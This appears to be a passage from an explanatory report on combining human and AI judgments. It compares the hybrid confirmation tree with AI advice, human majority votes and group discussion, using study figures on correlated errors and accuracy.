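How people responded to disagreement explains both figures. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and the person initially disagreed. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of these cases, while advised people adopted its answer in only 34%. In another 13% of all cases, the AI was wrong and the person initially disagreed. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of these, while advised people kept their own correct answer in 80%. Compared with advising people, the tree gained about 7.8 percentage points from the AI's correct answers and lost about 4.3 from its wrong ones.

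If human and AI errors were independent, tie-breakers would be equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. The fall from 71% to 47% suggests that cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. An organisation that mainly wants people to catch the AI's errors may therefore do worse with the tree than with stubborn advisees.

### How fair the comparison is

Nobody in these studies used the tree. The simulated tie-breakers were ordinary participants who didn't know their answer would settle a dispute. Real tie-breakers might take more care with a disputed case, or they might guess that the AI had disagreed with a colleague and side with the colleague. The first person might work less carefully, knowing that someone else will catch some of the errors, as doctors may have done in the kidney trial described earlier. Only a trial in which people follow the procedure can measure these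 effects.

The adoption rates are also partly estimates. In four datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to use the difference between the groups to infer who would have changed their mind.

A larger objection is that the tree uses more labour. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, while each advised person worked alone. Some of its advantage may come from involving two people, and an equal test would give advised people a colleague to consult on disputed cases. In a labelling project that pays $1 per judgment, 1,000 items in the worked example would cost $1,000 with advice and $1,380 with the tree. For the extra $380, the tree would get about 72 more items right, which is a little over $5 per additional correct item.

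### Comparison with a human majority

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with a majority vote among three people on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. In their version of the vote, a third person judges a case only if the first two disagree. The tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments and was more accurate in every dataset, by between 2.3 points for rearrest and 10.4 points for one of the skin cancer sets. It was also more accurate than crowds of 15 people.

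However, in all six datasets the tree was less accurate than the machine alone. The formula that assumes independent judgments would not predict this where the machine was only slightly better than people, as it was for rearrest. Berger and colleagues attribute the result to correlated errors. They measure the correlation with kappa and model it as if the AI and the tie-breaker each copied the first person's answer on a random share of cases. This copying is hypothetical and represents whatever makes the judges alike.

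Suppose the accuracies are the same as before, and kappa is 0.2 between the first person and the AI and 0.4 between the two people. The table shows the results.

| Procedure | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 78.4% | 73.0% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| AI alone | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Most of the tree's loss comes from cases where the first person is wrong and the AI is right. An independent tie-breaker would decide 70% of these correctly, but one who tends to think like the first person decides only 42% correctly. The tree is still better than the human majority because one of its three votes comes from the AI, which is more accurate than the human judges and less like them. In five of the six datasets, people's judgments resembled each other's more than the AI's.

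The same consideration applies to choosing a person or another model as the second judge. In the study by Shi and colleagues, a human committee's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while the errors of Sonnet and Gemini correlated at 0.60. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the mixed pair is equivalent to 1.4 independent judges and the pair of models to 1.25. Someone who always picked the right answer when either judge gave it would be correct 78% to 79% of the time with a committee and a model, but only 75% with the two models.

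A machine's vote also has a practical advantage, because its developers can adjust how readily it flags a lesion as cancer. If the AI in the tree flags almost every lesion, two doctors have to agree that a lesion is harmless to dismiss it. If it flags almost none, two doctors have to agree that a lesion is cancer. A screening programme can choose a setting between these extremes based on how it weighs missed tumours against false alarms. In each of the six datasets, at least one setting produced fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the human majority.

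### When the model is better than the people

The tree can overrule the AI only if both people reject its answer. It is therefore more accurate than the AI alone only if, on those cases, the two people are right more often than the AI. With independent errors, this requires

$$p_{AI} < \frac{p_H^2}{p_H^2 + (1-p_H)^2}$$

For people who are right 70% of the time, the limit is 84.5%. In the next table, their accuracy stays at 70% and the AI's varies, with the same adoption rates as before.

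| AI alone | One person with AI advice | Hybrid confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.5% | 74.2% |
| 80% | 75.4% | 82.6% |
| 90% | 77.8% | 86.8% |
| 95% | 79.0% | 88.9% |

Real people would probably follow a 95% accurate AI more often than the table assumes, which would raise the middle column. The tree would be right at most 91% of the time, even with a perfect AI, because two mistaken people would outvote the AI in 9% of cases.

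The averages from the ten datasets suggest that the tree had already lost its advantage over the AI. Two people wrongly overruled the AI in about 6% of cases (29% of the 21% in which it was right and the first person disagreed). They rightly overruled it in another 6% (47% of the 13% in which it was wrong and the first person disagreed), so the tree was very roughly as accurate as the AI alone. The AIs were mostly specialised classifiers, and the most accurate was right 87% of the time.

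That AI judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented, a task on which unaided people were right only 51% of the time. The tree would be right on about 70% of the reviews, according to the formula. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 conditions in which people received explanations or other information along with, or instead of, the AI's answer. The tree was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two, and less accurate in three. Those three all involved the hotel reviews, though one of the differences could be chance. The tree trailed by the most, 6 points, when people saw the AI's answer together with a statement of how accurate the AI was. People who can barely do a task add little as tie-breakers, and it helps them most to know how far to trust the AI.

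According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the person was the better judge, the person and AI together outperformed the person alone by about 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical analysis, adds that as the person's and the AI's information overlaps more, there is a narrower range of AI ability in which an advised person can outperform both the AI and an unaided person.

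Better models leave people fewer errors to correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared crowdworkers with GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, science, long texts and deception. The model was right on 69% of the test items and the human majority on 50%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. The researchers then chose between the two answers using each side's stated confidence, adjusted to match its past accuracy. This raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The participants were not experts, and experts might have corrected many more of the model's errors on the science questions.

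It is hard to identify the items on which people are right. On the deception questions, the model's confidence did not predict whether its answer was correct. The possible gain was larger in Shi and colleagues' study, where a perfect choice between committee and model would have raised accuracy from 65% to 78%. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and judges. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination afterwards, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

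AI help may stop people from making the few corrections they would otherwise have made. Unaided committees in the same study were right on 36.7% of the questions that the Sonnet model got wrong. Committees whose members had seen up to three candidate answers from that model, in random order and with a short reason for each, were right on 20.6%. Their overall accuracy was still close to that of the unaided committees (61.7% versus 62.5%) because they did better on the questions that the model got right. A team that monitors only overall accuracy would therefore not notice such a loss. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not establish that the help caused these differences.

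If a model is clearly better than the available annotators, giving their votes the same weight as its answer will probably make the results worse. A specialist tie-breaker can still help. If annotators are right on 70% of items and the model on 95%, they disagree on 32% of items, and the model is right on 89% of those. The specialist would have to be right on more than 89% of these disputed items, which are likely to be harder than average. A team can test this by having specialists judge a sample of disputed items blind and separately checking who was right.

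Some organisations will accept a loss of accuracy because, in the tree, at least one person independently reaches every final decision. This matters where the law or the public demands a responsible human, and it is a stronger safeguard than having someone sign off on an AI's recommendation. The organisation should still know how much accuracy it is losing.

The tree's decisions are also a poor answer key for testing its AI, because the AI's judgments help determine them. If people are right 70% of the time and errors are independent, an AI that is right only 60% of the time would match the tree's decisions on 75% of items. The team still needs the blind human answers for testing.

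### Discussion after private votes

Instead of asking a tie-breaker, a team could let annotators discuss the items on which their private votes differ. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured what a discussion added for 127 of the 507 human judges in their study. Each of the 127 first chose between two statements about a technology such as supersonic aircraft or quantum computers. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and chose again in private. Finally, they talked in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator, and gave a third answer.

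Reading the debate appeared to help. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63%, although the improvement in this group could be chance. Accuracy was almost unchanged after the discussion, at 62%, with seven people switching from the right answer to the wrong one and six switching the other way. Yet average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100, much as it had in the Zurich estimation experiment.

With so few changes, the data are compatible with a true gain or loss of about 6 points. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without talking. The result conflicts with the experiments mentioned earlier in which groups improved by revising independent votes. Perhaps people had little new evidence to share, because everyone in a room had read the same debate and few knew much about the subject. Annotators who have noticed different details in a long document might gain more.

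Carro and colleagues report higher accuracy from voting, but their study did not compare voting with discussion directly. They formed 72 groups of three afterwards, from people in several parts of the study who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 45 groups (62.5%), or 47 (65.3%) when more confident votes were given more weight. In the conditions these voters came from, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. A majority of three independent people with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, which is roughly how well voting did. People in the discussion rooms were already right 63% of the time as individuals, so a fairer test would compare the majority view in each room before and after discussion.

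Adding AI participants made little difference. Another 105 people discussed the question with two language models, each of which argued for one of the statements. Nine people corrected their answer and six abandoned a correct one, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Discussion among copies of one model carried a clearer risk. The researchers told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. When panels of three had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels that were free to disagree, a lone copy with the right answer yielded to the others 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a lone copy with the wrong answer. Panels of seven drawn from different models, with varied personas, improved from 58% to 64%.

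If a team does hold discussions, it can limit them to items on which the private votes differ and store the later answers as revisions. It can then count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, as it would after revealing a model's answer. If discussion spoils as many answers as it corrects, the team can go back to using the private votes.
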